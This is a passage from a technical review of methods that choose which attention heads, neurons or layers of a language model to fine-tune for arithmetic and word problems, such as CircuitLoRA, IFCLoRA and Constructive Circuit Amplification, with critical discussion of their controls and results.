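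That comparison may make the merged circuit look better than it is. The two-step problems contain both operations, so either single-operation circuit might also resemble the two-step circuit fairly closely. Comparing each one directly with the two-step circuit would show whether merging adds anything.

The original model solved 0.9% of the two-step problems. These are the results after training:

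| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LoRA rank 16 | 61.1% |
| LoRA rank 32 | 64.7% |
| CircuitLoRA, layers from the two-step circuit | 67.2% |
| CircuitLoRA, layers from the merged circuit | 65.5% |
| Random layers | 62.3% |

The merged circuit did nearly as well as the two-step one and scored 3.2 points higher than random layers. The rounding of the scores suggests that the test had 1,000 problems, and if so, the 3.2-point lead could be due to chance.

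### Choosing layers without a completed run

CircuitLoRA requires fine-tuning the model, analyzing its circuits and then fine-tuning it again. Merging circuits saves some of this work only if someone has already trained the model on the simpler tasks.

Two newer methods avoid the full first training run. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, train briefly on 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate, then extrapolate from the weight changes to estimate which components will matter once training is complete.

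*IFCLoRA* (Zhang, Liu and Cheng, 2026) sets the output of each attention matrix to zero in turn on 128 example problems and measures how much the outputs of the next 15 matrices change. It then gives a higher rank to matrices on strong paths from the input to the output, with a small adjustment for their gradients. This requires no prior training and took 34 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with three and a half hours for the training itself.

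IFCLoRA has its own random control, which keeps the same set of ranks but shuffles them among the matrices. Averaged over three seeds, the GSM8K scores were:

| Model | Equal ranks | Shuffled ranks | Chosen ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 42.1 | 46.4 | 51.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 67.8 | 68.8 | 71.1 |

Unequal ranks helped a little even in the wrong places, perhaps because IFCLoRA also scales each adapter's update according to its rank. Putting the unequal ranks in the chosen places more than doubled the gain in both models.

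## Constructive Circuit Amplification on mathematical word problems

CircuitLoRA and IFCLoRA select which parts of a model to train. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (CCA; Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also selects the training data. CCA finds the token at which a solution goes wrong, learns which heads and MLP neurons make a better token more likely there, and trains only those components. It raised the accuracy of four models on GSM-Symbolic by 4.4 to 11.4 points. However, training without restricting the components, using the same tokens and loss, raised it by 4.2 to 12.1 points. The choice of components therefore seems to explain little of the gain.

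CCA is based on the idea that fine-tuning mostly strengthens circuits a model already has. Prakash and colleagues also assume that sound and faulty mechanisms compete inside a model. On this view, a model that usually reasons well can still get a problem wrong because a faulty mechanism dominates at one step, and amplifying the sound mechanisms should correct the error.

### Finding the token where a solution goes wrong

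GSM-Symbolic has 100 problem templates with 50 versions of each. Prakash and colleagues used 26 versions of each template for training, 4 for validation and 20 for testing. They trained each model only on templates where its accuracy was below 80%. That left 26 templates for Google's Gemma-2-9B and 78 for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The other two models, OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B, come from the Allen Institute for AI. All four were tuned to follow instructions.

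The model first solves each training problem by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step. If the answer is right, the researchers sample less probable tokens to get a wrong solution, and if it is wrong, they sample to get a right one. Sampling doesn't always produce the opposite result, so 20% to 39% of the problems drop out, including any that the model never solves.

Prakash and colleagues call the token that makes a solution go wrong the pivotal token, and they try two ways of finding it. The prefix method takes the first token at which the two solutions differ. In their example, a school has 67 fourth graders, of whom 38 are girls, and some children are absent. Gemma-2-9B's two solutions first differ after "38 are girls", where one has a comma and the other a full stop. The full stop doesn't cause the error, because the model still gets the right answer if it continues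 greedily from there.

The branching method tests each token of the sampled solution in turn. It gives the model the first token and lets it finish greedily, then the first two tokens, and so on, until the final answer changes. If $f$ is the answer the model reaches from a given beginning, token $y_k$ of a wrong solution is pivotal when

$$f(y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}) \text{ is right and } f(y_1,\dots,y_k) \text{ is wrong.}$$

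In the school problem, this happens after "6 girls were absent, but". If the next token is "no", the model fails to use information in the question and gets the answer wrong. The training example consists of the text through "but", the desired token "the" and the undesired token "no". When the greedy solution is the wrong one, the desired token is the first sampled token that makes the answer right.

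The branching method is much slower, since a pivotal token at position 60 takes about 60 completions to find. It also relies on one greedy completion per position. A tiny change in a later logit can change that completion's answer, so a token may count as pivotal even though it barely affects the model's chance of solving the problem. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes an earlier search for pivotal tokens that measures this chance directly by sampling many completions after each token (529 in the published example). It looks for tokens that change the success rate by a large amount, such as 20 percentage points or more. The Phi-4 team used these tokens for direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one output over another.

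### Learning which components to amplify

The second stage learns a mask with one entry for each head's query, key and value outputs and one for each MLP neuron. In models where heads share keys and values, the shared ones get a single entry. An entry $m_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and changes the component's output $h_i$ to

$$m_i \cdot 2h_i + (1-m_i)\,h_i = (1+m_i)\,h_i$$

An entry of 1 doubles the output and an entry of 0 leaves it unchanged. Doubling a head's value output doubles what the head writes to the residual stream. Doubling its query or key output doubles its attention scores, which shifts more of its attention to the tokens that already scored highest.

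With the model's weights frozen, Prakash and colleagues adjust the mask to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = -(\text{logit}_{\text{desired}} - \text{logit}_{\text{undesired}}) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term rewards a wider gap between the two tokens, and the second applies a penalty of $\lambda$ for each component switched on. In an invented example, "the" leads "no" by 0.30, and doubling one head widens the lead to 0.34. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the gain of 0.04 exceeds the penalty, so the head enters the mask, but a neuron that adds 0.002 does not. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01, so at the low end a component could qualify with a very small effect.

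This search avoids two weaknesses of the one behind Precise SFT. It includes problems the model gets wrong, which Zhang and colleagues discarded, and it recomputes everything after a doubled component, so it captures effects that pass through later heads. Doubling is also closer to the purpose of training than a knockout is, because it tests whether more of a component's current output would help. It can still miss a component that would help only by producing a different output.

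The search is not specific to arithmetic. The mask for Gemma-2-9B includes whatever helps the model favor "the" over "no" in the school problem, and the desired tokens in about 500 other problems. Prakash and colleagues read the models' wrong solutions and found that most errors were in reasoning rather than calculation. The selected heads may therefore have little in common with those that carry operands in "3 + 5 =".

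### How much of the model the masks cover

With branching data, the masks cover between 0.17% and 1.59% of components. The abstract that the machine-learning conference ICLR lists for *Constructive Circuit Amplification* also gives the 1.59% figure. These percentages make the masks sound smaller than they are, because a neuron counts as one component and so does a head's query matrix, which has many times more weights. Almost all the components are neurons, but much of what the masks select is in the heads:

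| Model | Share of components | Query heads selected | MLP neurons selected | Approximate share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17% | 337 of 672 | 649 | 7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59% | 180 of 208 | 3,969 | 8% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.44% | 767 of 1,600 | 1,567 | 4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25% | 376 of 1,024 | 494 | 3% |

The last column is an estimate from the size of each model's matrices and includes the selected key and value heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the mask covers 87% of all query heads. Even the smallest share, 3% of the weights in OLMo-2-7B, is about three times the share that Precise SFT trained in LLaMA2-7B.

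The masks also vary between runs. For Gemma-2-9B, the number of selected neurons has a mean of 649 and a standard deviation of 449, and the number of query heads has a standard deviation of 110. Prakash and colleagues don't report how many components the masks from different runs share. If the overlap is small, it would be hard to regard any one mask as the circuit for correct reasoning.

### Up to 50 updates

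In the third stage, Prakash and colleagues remove the mask, so no output is doubled, and train the weights of the selected components. The loss is the negative of the gap between the two logits, without the sparsity penalty. They compute each gradient over the whole dataset and make 50 updates. They check accuracy on 400 validation problems every two updates up to the tenth, then every ten, and keep the most accurate version. They also try seven learning rates.

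CCA differs from supervised fine-tuning in what it trains on, as well as in which components it updates. Supervised fine-tuning trains on a whole supplied solution, including many tokens the model would have written anyway. CCA trains on one choice per problem, which comes after text the model wrote itself, so the model doesn't have to learn a new way of setting out solutions.

The loss never levels off as the desired token's lead grows. Increasing the lead from 5 to 6 lowers the loss as much as turning a deficit of 0.5 into a lead of 0.5, though only the second change affects which token the model prefers. In some training pairs, the desired token leads from the start because the pairs come from problems the model already solved with greedy decoding. Choosing the version with the best validation accuracy presumably stops training before these leads grow large enough to do damage.

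### Gains with and without the mask

Prakash and colleagues repeated the third stage with no mask, so that training could change any component. The table shows the gains with branching data, in percentage points, on the 2,000 test problems. The CCA figures are means and standard deviations over three seeds; the LoRA figures come from one run per setting.

| Model | Original accuracy | CCA, masked | CCA, unmasked | LoRA |
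|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 7.4 ± 1.5 | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 11.4 ± 1.0 | 12.1 ± 0.9 | 16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 4.4 ± 0.5 | 4.2 ± 0.6 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 5.5 ± 0.6 | 6.7 ± 1.2 | 0.7 |

The mask helped slightly in two models and hurt slightly in the other two. The largest difference, 1.2 points in OLMo-2-7B, has a standard error of about 0.8, so chance could explain all four differences. In their discussion, Prakash and colleagues give 12.1 points as the method's largest improvement, but that figure comes from training without the mask.

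The choice of token mattered more. The next table shows the gains averaged over the four models, along with results on four general tests: TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, and the humanities and STEM (science and mathematics) parts of MMLU.

| Training | Mean gain on GSM-Symbolic | Mean change on general tests | Largest drop on any general test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix data, masked | 3.2 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Prefix data, unmasked | 4.8 | −0.4 | −4.0 |
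| Branching data, masked | 7.2 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Branching data, unmasked | 7.5 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| LoRA | 6.8 | +0.2 | −2.0 |

Switching from prefix to branching data raised the mean gain by 4.0 points with the mask and 2.7 without it. Adding the mask lowered the mean gain by 0.3 points with branching data and 1.6 with prefix data. Most of the 1.6-point loss comes from Gemma-2-2B, which gained 9.1 points from training on prefix data without the mask but only 2.9 with it. If many of the prefix tokens are arbitrary, like the comma and full stop in the school problem, a mask learned from them may well exclude components that need to change.

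*Cliff Tokens* (Ko et al., 2026) provides separate evidence that training on a few well-chosen tokens can improve mathematical performance. Preference training on single tokens that trigger failures in GSM8K solutions raised accuracy by up to 6.6 points across several benchmarks. Training helped at points where the model was uncertain, but not at points the paper calls deterministic. CCA's data probably also lean towards uncertain points, because CCA keeps only problems for which the model can produce both a right and a wrong solution.

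It is less clear how much of CCA's gain comes from the choice of tokens and how much from the loss. No run applied the same loss at randomly chosen positions, and none used supervised fine-tuning on the same problems with every component trainable. The prefix runs come closest to the random-position comparison, and they still produced some improvement.

The unmasked runs also don't show whether the components in the mask are better than randomly chosen ones. Perhaps training these particular heads is an efficient way to get the gain and training an equally large random set would fail, but Prakash and colleagues didn't try random masks. In Gemma-2-2B, a random mask of the same size would differ mainly in its key and value heads and its neurons, because any two sets of 180 query heads out of 208 share at least 152.

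### General abilities

The best evidence for the mask comes from Gemma-2-9B, which Prakash and colleagues trained on prefix data. The model gained about 4 points on GSM-Symbolic with or without the mask, but its TriviaQA score fell by 4.0 points without the mask and by only 0.4 with it. Gemma-2-2B shows a weaker version of the same pattern. It lost 1.3 points on TriviaQA and 1.6 on TruthfulQA without the mask, but with the mask it gained 0.8 on TriviaQA and lost 0.7 on TruthfulQA.

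This advantage disappears with branching data. No general score fell by more than 0.6 points in any of the four models, with or without the mask. So the mask may protect a model from badly chosen training tokens but be unnecessary when they are well chosen.

Even the unmasked run's drop on TriviaQA could have come from a higher learning rate in that run. Prakash and colleagues chose the learning rate by accuracy on GSM-Symbolic and don't report which rate each condition used. They also give no spread over seeds for the general tests, so differences of less than a point are hard to interpret.

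Good general scores distinguish Constructive Circuit Amplification less than they did Precise SFT, because here LoRA mostly preserved them too. LoRA's worst general results were in Gemma-2-2B, which lost 2.0 points on TruthfulQA and 1.0 on the humanities part of MMLU. This was also the model in which LoRA gained most on GSM-Symbolic.

### LoRA on different data

LoRA beat masked CCA in two models and lost in two. Prakash and colleagues applied LoRA at rank 16 to the attention and MLP parts of every layer, which trains less than 1% of the weights. They used ordinary fine-tuning on full solutions, with two passes over the problems from the same templates. The comparison therefore changes the data, the loss and the trainable weights at once.

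They decided against training LoRA on the pivotal tokens because those are a core part of CCA, and because they considered the dataset too small for LoRA. But it has only modestly fewer problems, 512 instead of 676 for Gemma-2-9B and 983 instead of 1,222 for OLMo-2-7B. Each problem does supply only one token to learn from instead of a whole solution, but unmasked CCA worked well when trained on the same dataset, with far more trainable weights than LoRA. Training LoRA on the pivotal tokens with CCA's loss would be a natural addition, since it might do as well as CCA.

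LoRA was also very sensitive to the learning rate. Of the 32 runs (eight rates for each of four models), 15 ended with lower accuracy than the original model. These are the results for the two models in which CCA came out ahead:

| Learning rate | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.7% | 73.9% |
| 0.00001 | 80.5% | 74.6% |
| 0.00002 | 79.3% | 64.4% |
| 0.00003 | 85.0% | 66.0% |
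| 0.00005 | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| 0.0003 | 60.1% | 44.2% |

Gemma-2-9B got its best score at a rate between two others that made the model worse, so the score could be a lucky run. Most of the losses don't look like general forgetting. At the highest rate, OLMo-2-7B lost almost 30 points on GSM-Symbolic, while its TriviaQA score rose from 62.2% to 63.8% and its MMLU scores barely changed.

A more likely cause is the solutions used for training. GSM-Symbolic comes with short worked answers based on those in GSM8K. If LoRA trained the models to imitate these answers, they may have lost a longer style of reasoning that worked better. Training LoRA on correct solutions that each model generated would avoid this problem. Until someone runs that comparison, CCA's 4.8-point lead over LoRA in OLMo-2-7B is weak evidence for training selected components.

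### Test problems from familiar templates

The test problems come from the same 100 templates as the training problems, so a model that has learned to write "the" instead of "no" after "6 girls were absent, but" can use the same correction in other versions of the school problem. The model may have become better at reading the question, or it may have learned a habit specific to that story.

The test templates that did not appear in training are a poor test of whether the improvement generalizes. For Gemma-2-9B, 74 templates were left out of training because the model already solved at least 80% of their problems. The gain of 7.4 points is 148 test problems, and all of them could be among the 520 that share a template with the training data. Prakash and colleagues could check this by scoring the two groups of templates separately in their existing results. Keeping some of the difficult templates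 out of training would be more informative.

They report no other test of word problems. The STEM part of MMLU includes several mathematics subjects, and training with branching data and the mask changed the score on it by between −0.1 and +0.8 points. Its questions are multiple-choice and cover many sciences, so a real improvement on word problems might barely change that score.

### Switching off faulty components

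In the later paper *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a learned mask in the opposite way, to find and switch off parts of the MLP layers that cause errors. The mask acts on individual rows of the MLP matrices and leaves attention heads alone. They first optimize it so that the model assigns a high probability to corrected versions of its wrong solutions. They then have the masked model write several solutions to each problem and use reinforcement learning to favor masks that lead to right answers. This second step is meant to address a limitation of any method based on fixed text, since the model may go wrong somewhere else when it writes freely.

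After removing rows that turn out to be unnecessary, they train the remaining ones, about 1.4% to 1.5% of all MLP rows, on the corrected solutions. GSM8K accuracy was:

| Model | Original | LoRA | Rows from the first step only | Final rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 88% | 87% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73% | 50% | 73% | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from switching the rows off, without any training. On a set of problems that Llama had mostly failed, accuracy rose from 6.0% to 69.0% when Liu and colleagues switched the rows off, and to 75.5% when they trained them instead. On Qwen's set, accuracy rose from 0% to 50.5% with the rows off and to 53.5% with training. Both sets include problems used to find the rows, so the results are better evidence of correcting known mistakes than of solving new problems.

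Liu and colleagues tested random sets of rows by switching them off, but didn't train them. For two types of error in each model, they put ten random sets of the same size through the same mask optimization. Switching off the resulting rows gave mean accuracies of 0% to 13.5%, compared with 90% to 95% for the rows their method had found. The closest they come to a training control is a comparison with rows from the first step alone, which the full method beat by 4 points. This suggests that a better choice of rows can help, but the first-step rows hadn't gone through the final pruning, so the two sets may also differ in size.

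## Whether parts found before training are the right parts to train

Precise SFT and Constructive Circuit Amplification both search a model for components to train, then train the ones they find. Both assume that the components a model uses now are the ones whose change would improve it. This holds only if training improves a skill mainly by strengthening the parts that already perform it, and if the best way to strengthen those parts is to change their own weights. Yu and Ananiadou's results are evidence against the second condition, because in Llama-7B their adapters worked best in layers below the heads that matter most.

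### Heads that survive arithmetic training

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that training strengthens existing parts. It compares Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Goat-7B was trained on synthetic arithmetic with LoRA, FLoat-7B on the same data without LoRA, and Vicuna-7B on users' conversations with a chatbot.

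The task they traced, though, is recalling what is in a box, not arithmetic. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and ends with "Box F contains the", and the model has to answer "apple". Llama-7B got 66% right and both models trained on arithmetic got 82%, so arithmetic training improved a skill that involves no calculation.

Prakash and colleagues ran several rounds of path patching, working backwards from the output, where Zhang and colleagues had stopped after one. They found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B. Some of these heads work out where in the prompt the right object is, some pass that position on, and others, the value fetchers, use it to fetch the object's name. The researchers then replaced the output of every other head with its average and tested the same 72 heads in all four models:

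| Model | Whole model | Only Llama-7B's 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of equally many heads scored 0% or 1%. The heads found before training clearly still account for most of the accuracy afterwards. But the last column overstates their contribution, because Llama-7B had most of the 82% accuracy from the start. Goat-7B gained 16 points, and the original 72 heads on their own deliver only 7 of them. The other 9 depend on heads outside the circuit.

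When Prakash and colleagues ran a new search on the two arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all the original ones. The added heads do the same jobs as the original ones, so the mechanism is the same but uses more heads. A method that trained only the original 72 would have left out about a hundred heads that ordinary training brought in. That number is somewhat uncertain because path patching has no natural cutoff for how many heads to include.

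They also copied head outputs from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B while both processed the same prompt. Copying the value fetchers' outputs alone raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. This doesn't show that training only the value fetchers would have worked, because earlier layers had also changed and could have improved the heads' outputs by improving their inputs. The value fetchers also come last in the circuit and write the answer, so copying their output from a better model is close to copying the answer. Copying only their weights into Llama-7B would have been a more useful test.

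### The doubt that began with facts

Hase and colleagues questioned localization in 2023, when they found that knowing where GPT-J stores a fact is almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. For each of 652 facts, they added noise to the subject's name, measured which MLP layers' outputs restored the right answer, and then rewrote the fact by editing a single layer.

Part of the explanation is that average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues edited except the last, so there was little variation for the measurements to predict. That can't be the whole explanation, because the measurements also added little when they tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and other aims. One of those aims, making the model more confident of facts it already knew, is fairly close to what arithmetic training does. Across these combinations,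 the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the measured location added at most 3.2 points. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some of them happen to.

This may not carry over to arithmetic, and they warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. An edit to a fact only has to produce one fixed answer, and almost any layer can raise the logit of "Sweden". The answer to a sum depends on the operands, which reach the last position through a small number of heads, so raising the logit of one fixed answer from another layer won't work. This is a reason to expect location to matter more for arithmetic. But training can also help by improving what those heads receive, as the early adapters in Llama-7B may have done.

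### Measuring how far a circuit moves

*Navigating by Old Maps* directly tests whether a circuit found before training is a good guide to what to train, and arithmetic is one of its main tasks. The problems look like "What is (2 - 8) - 4?", and Mistral-7B solved fewer than 40% of them before training. In most of the experiments, the model learns one task while a second term in the loss is meant to preserve its answers to OpenBookQA, a four-option science test.

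The components here are smaller than heads: the query, key, value or output matrix of one head, or one matrix of an MLP layer. Every edge $e$ between two components has an effect $I_e$, the size of the change in the model's logits when the researchers patch that edge. Circuit distance adds up how much these effects change during training:

$$CD = \sum_e \left|\,I_e^{\text{after}} - I_e^{\text{before}}\,\right|$$

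They then divide by the range of the effects to make tasks comparable. In an invented example, three edges have effects of 0.5, 0.3 and 0 before training and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 after it. The distance before scaling is 0.3 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.7.

Circuit stability measures whether a model has settled on one circuit. The researchers draw two random samples, each a fifth of the task's examples, compute the edge effects on each, and take the rank correlation between the two lists. A value of 1 means the edges rank in the same order in both samples. When the distance is large, high stability suggests that the task has moved to other components and settled there, while low stability suggests that the model is still reorganizing.

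When Mistral-7B was trained on arithmetic with nothing frozen, its accuracy rose by 32.6 points. The attention part of the circuit moved a distance of 1.67 × 10⁻⁵, with a stability of 0.45, while the MLP part moved 0.67 × 10⁻⁵, with a stability of 0.66. If attention heads move this much, a list of key heads made before training could quickly become outdated.

There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, circuit distance also grows when the same edges get stronger. Doubling the two working edges in the invented example gives a distance of 0.8, more than the 0.7 above, although no new edge takes part. So a large distance is compatible with what Prakash and colleagues found. Second, on three other tasks, the researchers trained only on examples that Mistral-7B already got right, yet the attention part moved by 0.80 to 1.06 and accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points. So some of the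 movement on arithmetic probably has nothing to do with getting better at arithmetic.

### Training only the located parts

*Navigating by Old Maps* then compares training the whole model, only the 800 most important components, and only 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. On arithmetic, both restricted versions did better than training the whole model, but training the most important components had no real advantage over training random ones. The paper says at one point that arithmetic accuracy never rose above its starting level, but its tables show scores that start below 40% and end above 70%.

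The researchers repeated the restricted runs with nine different numbers of components, from 500 to 4,000. These are the averages over all nine:

| | Located components | Random components |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic accuracy | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| OpenBookQA accuracy | 25.3% | 25.0% |
| Circuit distance | 1.30 | 1.31 |
| Circuit stability | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Conflicts between the two tasks' circuits | 1,135 | 1,141 |

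This is the closest anyone has come to the control missing from Precise SFT, and the located components do only slightly better. But this experiment trains eight hundred components, about a fifth of the model, and, as in the random-head runs of *ALPS*, most of the learning may happen in the MLP matrices among them. A good choice could matter more when as little of the model is trained as in Precise SFT. There is also evidence for choosing parts before training, since IFCLoRA picks its matrices that way and beat the same ranks in shuffled places.

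The paper's more surprising finding is that circuits moved further when training was limited to the located components than when everything could change. For arithmetic it shows this only in graphs. It gives numbers for induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". After ten epochs of training on induction alone, the results were:

| Trainable parts | Circuit distance | Accuracy |
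|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.35 | 88% |
| Random components | 1.69 | 92% |
| Located components | 1.72 | 89% |

The proposed explanation is that the search finds only some of the components that training would have used, and with the rest frozen, the model has to learn the same skill less directly. That may be right, but training random components moved the circuit almost as far. The extra movement therefore seems to come from restricting training at all, presumably because a model with fewer adjustable parts has to change each of them more. It is weak evidence about whether the search chose badly.

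It's also unclear whether the movement does any harm, since on arithmetic the restricted runs moved further and scored higher. In all three induction runs, accuracy fell from 45% to zero by the second epoch and started to recover only in the fourth or fifth. Ordinary fine-tuning at a sensible learning rate doesn't usually do this, so some of the distance may come from the model losing the skill and then relearning it.

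*Navigating by Old Maps* argues that localization looks better than it is because most tests of it concern facts, which depend more on MLP layers, whose circuits change less. In one comparison, the researchers made Mistral-7B unlearn a body of biological knowledge. Training the located components beat training random ones by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on retaining OpenBookQA. When the model unlearned induction instead, the margins were 0.3 and 0.8. These results are in tension with those of Hase and colleagues, who found that localization didn't help with facts. But erasing a whole subject differs from rewriting one fact, and two points is a small margin, so neither result refutes the other.

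### Different learning goals, different layers

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, show that where training happens can matter a lot, even if random parts do as well as located ones. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA either in all 32 layers or in a block of eight early, middle or late layers. They chose the blocks by depth, without looking for important components.

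They set five learning goals, all with invented material: new words for familiar things, made-up facts, rules about when to take an action, causes and effects, and procedures with several steps. None is arithmetic, though the procedures are the closest because the model has to check that every required step is complete. These are three of the results, averaged over three seeds. "Learning" is accuracy on direct and reworded questions, and "transfer" is accuracy in new situations.

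| Goal | Early | Middle | Late | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words, learning | 97.2% | 86.4% | 76.3% | 99.7% |
| Facts, learning | 32.4% | 38.0% | 52.1% | 89.6% |
| Procedures, transfer | 33.8% | 62.4% | 58.7% | 68.7% |

Adapters in all layers have four times as many trainable weights as those in a single block, so Ramnauth and Scassellati ran two sets of controls with roughly equal capacity. One raised the rank in the blocks from 8 to 32, and the other cut the rank in all layers from 8 to 2. The order of the blocks mostly stayed the same. For facts, rank-2 adapters in all layers still reached 87.2%, compared with 50.9% for rank-8 adapters in the late block. For transfer on procedures, adapters in all layers reached 69.8% and those in the middle block 65.3%.

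So a model can learn much more when the trained weights are spread through it than when the same number sit in the best of three blocks. This is a reason for caution about any method that concentrates training, though perhaps a weaker one for Precise SFT, whose heads are scattered over many layers.

The procedures are a poor stand-in for arithmetic. In all five models that Ramnauth and Scassellati tried, training middle layers gave better transfer than training early ones, whereas Llama-7B did best on two-digit sums with adapters in its early layers. Their results support choosing where to train based on the goal, but they don't show that a search for components that are already important would find the right place.

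### Layers that change and layers that matter

Another way to test the link is to fine-tune the whole model and see whether the layers that matter are the ones that change. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* with each of four models, the largest of them Llama-2-7B. They trained the models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, but did not test arithmetic.

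They measured how much the heads' attention patterns had shifted in each layer. They then scored the edges in the fine-tuned model with edge attribution patching, the simpler method that EAP-IG replaces, and added up the scores of the top 400 edges by layer. These edges matter, since patching them lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges.

Importance was concentrated in a few layers. The shifts in attention were more spread out, and the layers with the largest shifts were often not the important ones. Li and colleagues call the relation between importance and shift weak, but they show it in plots and give no correlation coefficient.

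This is weaker evidence against head-restricted training than it may seem. Li and colleagues measured changes in what the layers do, not in their weights. A head's attention pattern can change because its input from earlier layers has changed, and such changes accumulate with depth. In all four models, the representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, which one would expect even if the useful weight changes were much earlier. An important head may also change little because it already works well, which would make it a poor choice for training. To tell these cases apart, one could restore the original weights of one layer at a time in the fine-tuned model and measure how much of the gain disappears.

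### Limiting side effects

A defender of selection can argue that a search finds parts that are safe to change, without claiming that they are the best parts to improve. Even if training random heads taught the model just as much arithmetic, it might do more damage to its other abilities.

In the most relevant experiment, Li and colleagues found the components that two tasks shared, froze them, and trained everything else on one of the tasks. In all nine combinations they tried, the other task's score was 2% to 84% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. They don't report a control that freezes equally many random components, and freezing almost any components leaves fewer for training to damage. They also don't report how well the models learned the task they were trained on, which matters if the shared components are the ones both tasks need most.

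Their method identifies the parts of the model that other tasks depend on and protects them, whereas Precise SFT identifies the heads that arithmetic depends on and trains them. Zhang and colleagues did not look for heads that other tasks depend on, apart from one knockout test on humanities questions. Since a head can be vital for both arithmetic and another task, it seems an obvious next step to combine the two searches and train only heads that rank high for arithmetic and low for general tasks.

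The arithmetic runs in *Navigating by Old Maps* provide little evidence on whether parts found before training are the right ones to train. Scores on OpenBookQA were about 25%, which is what guessing would give on four-option questions, so they can't be used to measure forgetting. The number of conflicts between the two circuits was also nearly the same for located and random components. In Constructive Circuit Amplification, the mask protected general scores only when the training tokens were poorly chosen.

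### Searching again

If circuits move during training, one could search for them later. *Navigating by Old Maps* tries the extreme version of this. It trains the model with nothing frozen, finds the circuit in the result, then goes back to the original model and trains only those components. On arithmetic this did clearly better than using the original circuit, though the evidence is again a graph. CircuitLoRA, which beat random layers, also chooses what to train after a completed run. By then one already has a fully fine-tuned model, so the second run is worth the extra compute only if the resulting model is better or forgets less.

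Chen and colleagues, in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict the later circuit from a very short trial run. Let $E$ be a component's importance, $\Delta\theta$ the change in the weights during the trial, and $S$ the rate at which importance changes as the weights change. They estimate

$$E_{\text{after}} \approx E_{\text{now}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

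where $K$ says how many times further the full training will go in the same direction. Take an invented component with a single weight and an importance of 0.10. The trial moves the weight by 0.001, $K$ is 100, and $S$ is 2 at the start and 4 at the far end. The predicted importance is 0.10 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.40, so a component that looks marginal now could end up near the top of the ranking.

Nobody knows the right $K$ in advance, so Chen and colleagues average over ten values. They report that the prediction works better than searching the model after the trial run, and that its advantage grows as the task gets harder. A trial on 10% of the data worked worse than one on 1%. The method assumes that training continues roughly as it starts. With word problems, the model might mostly learn the format of the answers in the first updates, and the prediction would then be biased toward components that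 handle format.

An option that seems to need less compute is to train the chosen heads for a while, search again, update the list and repeat. AdaLoRA already does something similar with rank. But a second search over heads will tend to pick the same ones again, because the chosen heads will have improved while the others were frozen. Each new search would therefore need its own short trial run with every head unfrozen.

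How much this matters for arithmetic depends on how good the model already is at the task. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, circuits generally changed less on tasks that Mistral-7B had mostly mastered. LLaMA2-7B could already complete the simple sentences that Zhang and colleagues used to find their heads, so the heads for those sums may well stay the same. But it failed most GSM8K problems, and it is much harder to know in advance which heads it would use if it got better at word problems.

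## Other models, larger numbers and different prompts

Zhang and colleagues improved LLaMA2 on word problems by training 32 heads. For the approach to work elsewhere, a search has to find heads that matter in the new setting, and training those heads has to improve results there. Most of the evidence only addresses which heads matter. The most relevant training experiment is in *Memory or Reasoning?* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which applied Precise SFT to a newer model. Precise SFT beat full fine-tuning by 2 to 5 points on arithmetic expressions longer than any in the training data.

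A new model needs its own search for the attention heads that drive arithmetic, so only the procedure can carry over. With longer numbers or a different prompt, the model stays the same, and the weights it has already learned have to improve its answers to the new problems.

### Heads that share keys and values

The heads of LLaMA2-7B share no weights, but many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. This reduces the memory needed to store the keys and values of earlier tokens during text generation. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, so four query heads share each key-value head. For example, counting from zero, query heads 20 to 23 all use key-value head 5.

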